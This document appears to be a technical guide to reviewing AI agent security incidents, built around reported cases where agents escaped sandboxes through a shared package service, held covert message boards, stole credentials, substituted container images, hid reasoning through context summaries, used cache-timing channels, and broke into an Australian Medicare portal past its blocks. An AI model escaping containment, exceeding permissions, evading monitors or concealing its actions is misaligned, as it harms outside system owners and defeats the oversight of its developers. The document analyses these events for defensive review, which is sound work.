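| I | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | – |

A is two arrows from the internet, by way of P. An engineer who checks A's own network settings will find nothing wrong, because neither container connects to the internet directly. A is also two arrows from B, although nobody connected the two containers.

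If the engineers remove the connection between P and the internet, both agents lose the internet but can still leave each other messages in P. If they instead give each agent its own copy of P and leave both copies online, the agents no longer share an internal service, but A can post something on a public website and B can fetch it. AISI's agents communicated in much this way. One posted public messages on GitHub, and later agents found them and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. To separate A and B completely, the engineers would have to make both changes.

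A path in the graph may not be usable, because most connections have limits. P might accept only package requests and contact only a few registries, the public sites that distribute packages. The map should therefore show the limit on each arrow and the component that enforces it. If only P's own software restricts where P connects, one flaw in that software can remove the limit, whereas a separate firewall might still hold. Reachability is worth working out twice, first assuming that every limit holds and then assuming that an agent has taken control of the shared services. The safety of any node that appears only in the second result depends on those services having no exploitable flaw.

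### OpenAI's evaluation environment

OpenAI's environment was structured much like the example. OpenAI's technical report describes a research service that gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and package installation. Engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules varied with the dataset and workload. Some runs should have had no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing or package installation.

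Containers requested packages from Artifactory instead of public registries. This reduced direct outside access and made installation more reliable. Some workloads could also use WebCache, a centrally controlled service that supplied internet content.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory itself had internet access for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages. Many runs also shared the same copy of it. METR reports that Artifactory does not isolate one user's activity from another's, so agents in separate containers could notice each other installing packages before any of them had tried to communicate.

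The available routes differed between runs. The agent with the impossible spreadsheet task on May 8 had no internet access, but a training run on May 13 had WebCache. On May 26 agents used WebCache to read from and write to Hugging Face, and they set up a relay on its app-hosting service. A web search then went from the container through WebCache and the relay to a search engine. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity, which took place in an unrelated workload, to the July attack. A reviewer needs the configuration of the particular run, because a single map of the whole research environment would not show which runs had this route.

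In July, the main route from the container to the internet ran through Artifactory. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory. Anyone who had tested only the control on the direct route would have judged the environment secure.

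Once online, the agents reached Hugging Face by several routes, including the application at Modal and public web services that fetched pages for them. After the break-in, they used a public dataset on Hugging Face to exchange commands and results with the Hugging Face machines they controlled. The agents did not connect to those machines directly for this, so a list of direct connections would have missed the link.

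OpenAI's repair in early July shows the difference between fixing a component and changing which systems can connect to each other. When it rebuilt Artifactory, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions, removed a shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But containers could still send requests to Artifactory, and Artifactory could still connect to the internet. On July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used a different flaw to reach a public bug tracker.

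The agents resumed communicating because they still shared Artifactory. METR found that the main message board occupied one part of Artifactory, but agents also left messages in other parts. Another board had been active about five hours before the main one. On July 20, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. If a reviewer draws the message board as one component, readers may think that deleting it would have been enough to stop the communication.

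Shared storage can connect runs that never overlap. On July 19, agents powered by a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to regain administrator access. A map of the services running that day would not show where this access came from, so the map should also record what each shared service kept between runs and when staff last cleared it.

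Artifactory also stored container images, the templates from which OpenAI's systems could create evaluation targets. An agent replaced a trusted image in the cache with its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the substitute. If the agent's own target had started from it, the agent would have controlled the program it was supposed to attack. A reviewer who maps only the agent's outbound traffic will miss this path from the agent through Artifactory to the target.

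### Why "no internet access" is an inadequate entry

The containers in the July runs had no internet access, but reporting only that would have badly misled readers about what the agents could reach. OpenAI's first disclosure, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, was more informative because it described a "highly isolated environment" whose network access was limited to installing packages through an internal proxy and cache. A careful reader could infer that a proxy for public registries must connect to the internet. OpenAI's technical report later stated that the lack of direct access "proved insufficient" where runs could exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links.

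The phrase is also ambiguous. It can mean that the agent had no browser, that its container had no direct connection, that no path existed through any service, or that someone looked for a path and failed to find one. Only the last meaning implies that anyone tested the environment, and its value as evidence depends on how hard they looked.

Services not usually thought of as internet access can also provide it. After July, OpenAI reduced the connections through which models might get online but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then assigned AI agents to look for weaknesses (red-teaming). The agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave limited internet access.

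On September 20, during training, one of OpenAI's models got out of an environment that should have been offline and reached an outside chatbot. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI attributing this to a misconfiguration of DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. An engineer could easily leave DNS off a system diagram because almost every networked machine uses it.

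A better entry lists each service the container could contact, what that service could contact in turn, what limited each connection and who last tested the limit. For the July runs, it might begin: "Containers had no direct internet connection. They could send requests to Artifactory, which could connect to the internet to download packages. Many runs shared one copy of Artifactory and could write to it." From this, an engineer at another laboratory could work out that agents might reach the internet through Artifactory and leave messages there for other runs.

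### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first changes, from July 20, removed connections. It blocked its research containers from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It deleted the private links between the containers and WebCache, blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, and at first denied the containers all outbound network access. It also required every run in that environment to use a small virtual machine as its sandbox.

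The plan OpenAI published in August is meant to keep any single flaw from opening a path. High-risk runs may not reach the internet, either directly or through another service. They can use only a cached service, and other runs can fetch live pages only case by case. OpenAI is isolating high-risk runs independently at the sandbox and at the cluster, the group of machines that hosts them. It also plans network controls that a compromised run cannot change, which should hold against a compromised service too. These measures address the weakness in the five-node example, where P's own software might be the only limit on where P connects.

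By October, OpenAI had gone further and removed live internet access from all frontier training, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Agents now browse an "offline world" of saved web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that only authorised agents may communicate, and that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Some evaluations may therefore still have live access, so a reviewer will still have to check whether each run had it.

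Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet completely would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and he doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI's design instead cuts off the agents while its staff continue to work remotely. This is presumably one reason services such as logging and authentication still need connections across the boundary.

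OpenAI reports that in red-teaming, its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is encouraging, but other routes may exist, and the result depends on the monitors working. The agents did find ways out of virtual machines, and a way to communicate by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long the data took to load. Agents that share a processor can communicate this way without a network connection, so the map has to include the physical hosts. OpenAI says it has reported and fixed flaws in several virtual machines and added checks for attempts to collaborate.

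Monitoring therefore remains part of the design. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI said in a November publication that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. According to the article, the July incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

### How detailed the map should be

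An engineer could reasonably object that a full diagram would be out of date before anyone finished it. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments, which need access to many different resources. OpenAI's technical report also warns that security gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

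For a post-incident review, though, the map only has to be right for the time of the incident, but that state is harder to recover afterwards. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory two days before the agents got out through it again, and removed it after the attack, so an investigator inspecting the environment in August would have found neither version. A laboratory can avoid this problem by having its software save the network rules, service versions and permitted connections at the start of each run. Responders should save them again before they change anything. Engineers can then draw a dated map from these files and mark which connections they confirmed from traffic logs and which they know only from configuration or colleagues' memories.

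Engineers can leave a component off the map if it affected neither what an agent could reach nor who could observe the agent. They can draw ten thousand identical containers as one box, provided the map also records which services and hosts the containers shared.

Security is a stronger reason to keep detail out of the public version. Server names, software versions and firewall rules would help anyone planning to attack the laboratory, and might also help the laboratory's own agents. In July, agents that had got online read the ExploitGym paper and code and used what they found to make plans. A future agent might do the same with a published review of its own environment. Withholding these details offers only partial protection, since the July agents learned much of what they needed by exploring from inside.

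The practical answer is to keep the dated map inside the laboratory for authorised investigators and publish an abstracted version that shows functions and connections. Outsiders can still learn much of what they want to know from that version. Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) listed open questions, including how the model had left OpenAI's environment. An abstracted map would show the model's path from the container to the package service and then to the internet, without describing an exploit.

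Product names can come later. OpenAI's first disclosure described the package service by its function, as third-party software that acted as a proxy and cache. The August report named Artifactory and said that OpenAI had reported the vulnerabilities to JFrog and worked with it to validate patches. The function is enough for engineers elsewhere to check whether their own package service is online and shared between runs. Once a patch exists, they need the product's name so they know to install the patch.

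## Permissions granted, effective and used

A map of connections shows where an agent could send requests, but not what the system at the other end would let it do. Two agents may have the same connection to a package service while one can only download files and the other can also delete them. A review therefore has to record permissions as well as connections, and it should keep four things apart:

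- Granted permissions are what the laboratory's policy allows the agent to do.
- Effective permissions are what the agent's credentials and connections in fact let it do when the run starts, whatever the policy says.
- Used permissions are those the agent exercised, as far as the logs can show.
- Acquired access is whatever the agent gains during the run, for example by finding a password, exploiting a flaw or receiving a credential from another agent.

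One training run described in OpenAI's technical report involved all four. The agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time on a locally hosted social media site, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent was presumably meant to use its browser only to operate the site. It searched its environment and found that the browser had root privileges, which give full control of a machine. It used them to get root access for itself and then changed the time. The excessive effective permission existed before the agent acted, and the laboratory could have removed it by running the browser with fewer rights.

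Each mismatch needs a different response. If effective permissions exceed granted ones, engineers have a setting to correct, even if no agent has used the extra access. If an agent used more than the policy granted, it crossed a boundary. If an agent acquired access, someone has to revoke it and find out who owned it. The four entries also help a reviewer spot missing evidence. Any permission an agent used must have been effective at the start or acquired later, so if an action fits neither, some evidence is missing.

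### Ability and authorisation

Effective permissions and acquired access both describe what an agent is able to do. Authorisation is a decision by someone entitled to make it. For an outside system, the laboratory decides what its agent may do, and the system's owner decides who may use it. When agents in the July attack logged in to Hugging Face with other people's credentials, neither party had agreed. The server accepted the credentials because it could only check that they were valid.

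Approval from someone without the authority to give it does not authorise an action. Agents on the July message board gave each other assignments and approved each other's plans, and METR notes that some may have taken these messages as instructions. A reviewer should treat another agent's approval as authorisation only if the laboratory had given that agent the power to approve.

On July 10, agents requested access to private datasets on Hugging Face, and METR found that a few got it. OpenAI told METR that it had not observed any agent successfully create an account, so the agents probably used other people's accounts. An owner who approves such a request is relying on a false identity, which makes the approval less legitimate than it looks.

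The review should also cover the opposite mismatch, where an agent is authorised to do something but can't, because the missing access can contribute to an incident. The agent with the spreadsheet task in May was supposed to use the linked files but couldn't open them. OpenAI found that agents were especially likely to probe and exploit their environment when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

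### Filling in a permission record

A permission record needs eight fields. The table shows them for three kinds of access in the Hugging Face incident, based on what OpenAI and METR have published.

| Field | Package service, May to July 5 | Rebuilt package service, from July 6 | Hugging Face accounts, from July 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Many research runs, which the credential could not tell apart | Research runs, including the ExploitGym agents on the message board | One prototype agent found the tokens and offered them to others |
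| Tool and version | Artifactory, hosted by OpenAI; version not public | Artifactory, hosted by OpenAI; version not public | Hugging Face's public platform |
| Credential and owner | A shared credential from OpenAI | No shared credential in new runs; some requests needed no login | 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users |
| Scope | Granted: installing packages. Effective: also leaving files for other runs | Granted: installing packages. Effective: also creating directories that other runs could see | Write access through the users' accounts |
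| Sharing with other runs | Yes, by design | Runs shared the service itself | Yes, through the message board |
| Expiry | OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5 | OpenAI blocked access from July 20 | Not public |
| Approval needed | None reported for individual requests | None reported for individual requests | Consent of the account owners and OpenAI |
| Authorisation decision | Packages: yes. Messages between runs: no | Packages: yes. Messages between runs: no | No |

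The identity field should hold a run number that the laboratory assigns and the agent can't change, together with the exact model, the container and any parent agent. Agents on the message board chose their own names. METR describes one agent that named itself after its task and a later agent that had the same task and took a variant of that name. These names helped the investigators follow conversations, but an agent could presumably sign a message with any name.

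When an agent used a stolen token, its activity would have appeared to Hugging Face under yet another identity, the token owner's account. A reviewer has to link the run number to the credential, and the credential to that account. OpenAI lists poor attribution of a model's network activity among the risks its controls were supposed to address, but sharing one credential between many runs made attribution harder.

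The review should list each credential separately, with its account and the time of every test and use. According to OpenAI, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on July 10, confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens to the board. METR's account of the same morning mentions two working credentials. The two organizations may be counting different things, such as tokens and accounts, but neither report explains the difference. A reviewer could resolve it with such a list. The list should identify each token by a fingerprint, a short code computed from the token that doesn't reveal it, so that no one can steal the tokens from the review.

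The record should also include similar behavior from before the incident. An agent used one exposed Hugging Face token on May 13, and the agents that wrote to Hugging Face on May 26 had found six. A record of only the ExploitGym runs would make what the agents did with tokens in July look new.

The record should include more than the date each permission expires. On July 9 Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year, although the runs lasted days. Agents had also been creating accounts, beginning with two administrator accounts on June 26. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Deleting accounts would not have been enough to end the agents' access, because they had recovered a signing key from Artifactory's cache on July 19 and could use it to create new administrator credentials at any time.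 The record should list any key that can create other credentials and note when the laboratory replaced it.

Reviewers should judge authorisation separately for each action, since an agent can do both permitted and forbidden things with the same access. On July 13 agents used a Hugging Face key to read source code, change a private repository and propose the change in a draft pull request, which triggered an automated process. Nobody merged the change. An entry that said only "accessed source code" would omit the change. Reviewers can't judge every command in thousands of long transcripts, but they can limit their judgements to actions that changed something outside the agent's own container, used a credential issued to someone else or sent data out.

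### Why "package installation only" would have misled a reviewer

Someone could easily have written "package installation only" in the scope field for the July runs. That entry would give the purpose of the access, and probably an honest account of the policy, but not which operations the server would accept.

The old shared credential had the same problem. OpenAI's timeline calls it a "reader" credential, yet it let agents leave notes for one another in May. Words like "read" and "install" can mislead when a service stores copies of what its users request, because a request may change what the service holds.

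Agents could still leave messages after OpenAI removed that credential from new runs in early July. On July 8, they found that they could create directories in Artifactory's cache and that other agents could read the directory names. METR reports that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so a reviewer who checked only credentials might have missed it. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

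The agent that started the main board discovered the ability about seven hours before it used a directory name to ask other agents for help. In the meantime, it created test entries to see whether they might help it cheat. A monitor that compared the permissions used with those granted might have caught this before the board existed, unless ordinary package installations produce the same requests.

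A more accurate entry would be: "Agents could install packages, browse parts of the service without a login and create directories in its cache. Other runs could read the directory names." To write such an entry, engineers have to test the permissions. Before a launch, they could run a script inside an ordinary container to try listing, reading, creating, changing and deleting items on each service, both with the agent's credentials and with none. They would save the results with the run and explain or fix anything the policy doesn't allow. The script would reveal overly permissive settings, but not unknown vulnerabilities. On June 26, for example, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. A list of effective permissions drawn up at launch would not have included this acquired access.

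### Reachable files and permitted files in the Medicare case

A laboratory can ask its staff what access it meant to allow to its own package service, but they can't tell it what the owners of other websites meant to allow. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites in June "in ways they were not authorised to". The most serious case involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia for aggregate data from the country's public health insurance programme.

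Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The granted permission was fairly clear. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.

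The effective permissions were much wider. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then turned to the Medicare portal. In an email to Services Australia on September 10, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

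The agent could reach the files because of a flaw, but nobody had permitted it to read them. The missing password does not mean that the files were open to everyone. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocks telling the agent "no" and that the agent found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026). OpenAI also conceded that the access "should not have happened". Since the laboratory and the government agree, a reviewer can record that the access was not authorised.

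The low sensitivity of the data doesn't change that entry. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Both points belong in the assessment of harm, because the amount of harm an agent causes doesn't show whether it was authorised to act.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian organisations, where the answers are less clear. The table summarises all four cases, based on the statement that IT-Online reproduces.

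| Organisation | What OpenAI's models did | Was it permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | No |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics | Unclear; OpenAI says it depends on the agency's access policies |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through a public crime map and received application configuration, operational jobs and logs, and website metadata | Unclear; depends on what the bureau meant to offer |
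| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved aggregate statistics that appear to have been public; failed in separate attempts to bypass access controls | Statistics: probably. Attempted bypass: no |

The crime map shows why having a credential is weak evidence of permission. The public tool gives the browser credentials to request data, and the bureau evidently permits the requests that the map makes. It may not have meant to permit every other request that the same credentials allow. The bureau probably didn't intend to make its operational logs public, but only the bureau can confirm that.

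Before OpenAI published these details, Marles had said that the interactions with the other three organisations appeared to be "entirely normal" and to involve only public information. He may have known less at the time, or the government may regard all of this material as public. A reviewer should ask each owner which policy applied and record the answer. Until they answer, the entry should be "unclear", with the name of whoever can resolve it.

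Reviewers can reasonably treat published pages, and the functions a site's interface offers, as permitted unless the owner's terms restrict them. Most of the web works on implied permission, and no research agent could do its job if it had to ask before opening each page. Reviewers should look for specific authorisation when an agent continues after a refusal, uses a credential issued to someone else or makes a server do something its interface does not offer. By this test, the Medicare access was unauthorised and downloading published statistics was permitted. The Victorian case depends on whether the agency had meant the key to be public.

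A laboratory can record what an agent did and who had permitted it without deciding whether the agent's actions were legal. In the case of the Medicare access, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that an Australian government taskforce would consider whether a criminal offence had occurred.

In its September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but by September 28 it was reporting that the model had retrieved some. The correction matters because Services Australia has to replace any credential the model obtained. A review should keep both findings with their dates, so that anyone who acted on the earlier one knows to check again.

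### What narrow permissions cost

OpenAI could have given its agents less access, but that would have made its researchers' work harder. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against utility, but it gives no figures for how much research would have suffered under tighter controls, so outsiders can't judge whether it struck the balance well.

An agent that can't install a library may fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability. In an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, this could make a model look safer than it is. Separate credentials take engineering work when a laboratory launches tens of thousands of agents. Some of the July runs lasted for days, and a credential that expired too early would have broken them. Software can issue and renew credentials automatically, so most of the work is in building the system and keeping it reliable.

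Tight permissions can also encourage the behavior they are supposed to prevent, given that agents probed more when something they expected was missing. This is a reason to remove tasks that agents can't complete with their access. It is a weak argument for broad access, because AISI's agents had the internet from the start and some still took unsanctioned action against outsiders.

In the July attack, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took temporary credentials from one of Hugging Face's production machines. It could use them to read information about that machine and its workload, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for stored secrets and wider listings. The prototype, by contrast, stole a credential for a tool that managed access to many groups of machines. With that credential it could list about 54 destinations, and it had read-only access equivalent to an administrator's on one group.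 The Sol agent's narrower credentials limited what it could do after the theft. A permission record should include refused requests like the Sol agent's, because they are evidence that a limit held.

Laboratories can tighten some permissions with little effect on research. For example, giving an agent its own credential instead of a shared one lets investigators identify its activity without changing the work it can do. Removing internet access, however, can change what an evaluation measures. It makes sense to start with separate credentials and short expiry periods, and to debate restrictions that affect the results case by case.

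### When broad access was a deliberate choice

If staff chose broad access, as AISI did, the review should report it as a choice, not a misconfiguration. The entry should identify who made the decision and when, which runs it covered, and what the research needed that narrower access could not provide. It should also list the risks staff expected, the other controls they relied on, and the date they planned to revisit the decision.

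OpenAI's report does part of this. It acknowledges that many workloads shared the Artifactory credential by design, and it says the controls reflected the company's "understanding of the threat at the time". That may well be true, but it is too general to check, because people at OpenAI understood different things. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with cases of disallowed internet access. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the communication between agents. A reviewer has to find out what the people who approved the access knew, and whether they reconsidered it when new evidence arrived. Sharing a credential might have been reasonable in April, but by July 7, when cyber evaluations resumed, the company had much more reason to ask what agents could do with any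 access they shared.

The review should also separate the decision from its side effects. OpenAI chose to let many runs install packages from one service, but nothing in its report suggests that anyone chose to let those runs exchange messages. Readers who see the whole arrangement labeled "deliberate" will think OpenAI accepted a risk that it may never have noticed, while the label "unintended" would leave them unaware that someone approved the sharing that made the messages possible. Reviewers can avoid both errors by recording the access that staff approved on one line and what it turned out to allow on another.

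## Model version, inference settings and safeguards

GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents in the July attack, and OpenAI's research prototype powered the others. Sol may have been far less inclined to attack, but two equally inclined models would produce the same split if OpenAI had launched nineteen prototype agents for every Sol agent. A smaller imbalance would be enough if the prototype agents also had more time. A reviewer needs to know how OpenAI configured the runs to choose between these explanations.

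A configuration snapshot records the exact model, software and settings that an agent ran with. The system that launches a run can save one automatically, along with the network rules and permissions. The snapshot should include every value in use, because a launch command usually leaves many settings at their defaults, and defaults change. If anyone changes a setting during the run, the system should save a new snapshot with the time.

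| Field | What to record | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoint | Identifier and checksum of the saved weights | The skills and tendencies the agent brings from training |
| Harness version | Exact code, including tool definitions and automatic replies | What the model receives after each action, and when the run ends |
| System prompt | Full text | The limits and priorities the model starts with |
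| Temperature | Value, with any other sampling settings | How often the agent takes an unlikely step |
| Seed | Value, and which random choices it controls | Which of many possible runs takes place |
| Reasoning effort | Level chosen | How much the model reasons before it finishes |
| Token and time budget | Limits set and amounts used | How many approaches the agent can try |
| Context handling | Each summary of earlier work, with the text it replaced | Which facts and limits the model still has in front of it |
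| Parallel runs | Number for each model, with start and end times | The chance of rare behavior, and of contact between agents |
| Classifiers and monitors | Version, coverage, and whether each could block or only alert | Which actions succeed, and how soon staff learn of them |

### Identifying the model

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Models of similar size or from the same family can behave quite differently. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, but trained for more persistence and for collaboration between agents. The unreleased model whose agents regained administrator access on July 19 came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, but had different post-training. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.

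Laboratories can also lose track of checkpoints. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down. On July 29, they found and shut down another checkpoint, which had been in light use.

Results pooled across models can mislead too. In the cyber evaluation, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The overall rate of 8% of runs is therefore probably not accurate for either model, and a fair comparison would need the number of runs for each.

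Small differences between versions may be due to chance. AISI also measured how often models cheat in its cyber evaluations. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about three percentage points either way. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, these figures are not evidence that OpenAI's newer versions cheat less.

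### Temperature and seed

A model writes one token at a time. It scores each candidate token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, token $i$ has probability $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$.

Suppose the choice is between two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. The software picks the lower-scoring token about 12% of the time at temperature 1, under 2% at 0.5, and 27% at 2. An action takes many tokens, so these differences can add up. A higher temperature doesn't always mean more misbehavior, because if crossing a boundary has become the agent's most likely next step, lowering the temperature makes that step more frequent.

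The seed, the number that starts the random number generator, takes almost no effort to record, but it cannot be relied on to reproduce an incident. In principle, the same seed and inputs give the same output, but servers process many requests together, which can change the order of calculations and the rounding of results. One different token early in a run can lead the agent to a different plan hours later. The seed also does not control how fast a network replies or what other agents do.

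### Reasoning effort and budgets

OpenAI ran ExploitGym with a range of reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its products offer, and plotted the share of agents that took part in the message board against reasoning effort. It concluded that models were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the board the longer they could work.

There are several plausible reasons. An agent with more time can run out of legitimate methods and try others, and it has more chance to come across the board. It also overlaps with more of the other agents. Even a small constant risk adds up over a long run. An agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of crossing a boundary at each step will do so in about 5% of 500-step runs and 39% of 5,000-step runs.

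OpenAI's finding is harder to use to estimate how much a lower effort setting would have helped. OpenAI reports that participation could rise with both task difficulty and the number of reasoning tokens, but these are connected, because the number of tokens an agent uses depends partly on how badly it gets stuck. Staff choose the effort level before a run, so comparing effort levels avoids this problem if every level had the same mix of tasks. In its discussion of the chart, OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the case or how many agents ran at each level.

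A run's budget can encourage a behavior, but it can also end the run before the behavior appears. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked models to take over a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have stopped at least half of those runs before they succeeded. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI likewise found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes how capable agents appear. In an incident review, a one-day rerun would miss an attack that the agent first makes on its second day.

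### Context handling

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction. The model then loses access to anything the summary leaves out, unless the agent saved it elsewhere.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, note that compaction played a part in AISI's own incident. One summary they wrote for their simulated tests covers more than 19 hours of failed attempts and still lists which networks the agent may and may not attack. If a real summary dropped that list, a reviewer who read only the original task would wrongly believe that the agent still had those limits in its context.

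In July, some agents also tried to use compaction to hide how they had obtained an answer, according to OpenAI. That is another reason to keep each summary with the text it replaced.

### Safeguards on or off

Anthropic says it is standard for models to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards used in its released products, and OpenAI notes that AISI also disabled Sol's classifiers in its tests. A classifier that was off during an incident was therefore usually turned off deliberately, and a reviewer needs to know what was supposed to contain the agent instead.

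The snapshot should list the monitors attached to the run, because recording monitoring only as "on" can mislead. OpenAI had long monitored its agents' reasoning, but mostly when staff used coding agents, and not in the July evaluations.

After the incident, OpenAI tested its product safeguards on stored transcripts. One safeguard, auto-review, uses a second model to check tool calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

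Such tests are useful because they don't require a working copy of the model, but their results are probably optimistic. OpenAI improved its search for this kind of behavior after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't report how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. In a live run, a blocked agent might have tried another method. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and on June 27 staff traced one to the message board but let the evaluation continue.

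Inference settings can affect safeguards. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model could evade monitoring of its reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly when testers had instructed it to. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that involve less reasoning. If so, a monitor tested only at high reasoning effort could be less reliable at low effort.

### OpenAI's harness experiment

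OpenAI also tested whether its production setup would have changed the agents' behavior. It built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, then compared its production harness and system prompt with the lighter, generic system prompts it uses to evaluate research models. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production setup could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of the baseline.

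A hundredfold reduction is a very large effect and deserves follow-up by other laboratories, but OpenAI gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. Across 20,000 runs, the reduction would leave 100 attacking agents (one in 200) if half attacked infrastructure at baseline, but four (one in 5,000) if one in 50 did.

OpenAI is also inconsistent about which product it tested. It names the ChatGPT harness in the introduction to its alignment lessons and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in the detailed discussion. It may have run two experiments, or described one under two names. Anyone reproducing the setup would need to know which is the case, because the two products give a model different tools and instructions.

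The harness and system prompt also changed together, so the result can't show how much each contributed. The table shows which combinations OpenAI reported.

| | Evaluation harness | Production harness |
|---|---|---|
| Generic system prompt | Baseline | Not reported |
| Production system prompt | Not reported | Less than 1% of baseline |

The production prompt for Codex encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. If that text caused most of the reduction in attacks, another laboratory could get much of the benefit by adding a few sentences to its prompt, but if the harness caused it, the laboratory would have to change its software. The harness might also have reduced attacks simply by offering fewer tools or ending runs sooner. Running the two missing combinations of prompt and harness on the same tasks, with equal budgets, would separate these explanations.

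OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested either. It stopped all use of the prototype by July 25, so it must have used another model unless it ran the experiment in the first few days. It also doesn't report whether agents solved as many tasks under the production setup. That matters for evaluations because a prompt that prevented attacks by making the model give up early would also make it look less capable.

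### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra before its public release is described much more fully. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent would attempt a supply-chain attack, in which it plants malicious code in outside software that its target depends on. They placed agents in simulated cyber challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models produced all the tool results, so the agents could not reach any real system.

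The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios. They set aside the 10 that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing and used the other 90 to measure behavior more broadly. They ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns. Most runs began with a compaction summary, so the researchers could study the late stage of a long task without running the whole task. Reasoning effort was at its maximum unless otherwise noted, and the cyber classifiers were off.

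Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, the most severe stage, in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the first two figures as 29.2% and 6.3%. Some agents ran out of budget at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. The classifiers were off, and would probably have blocked much of this behavior.

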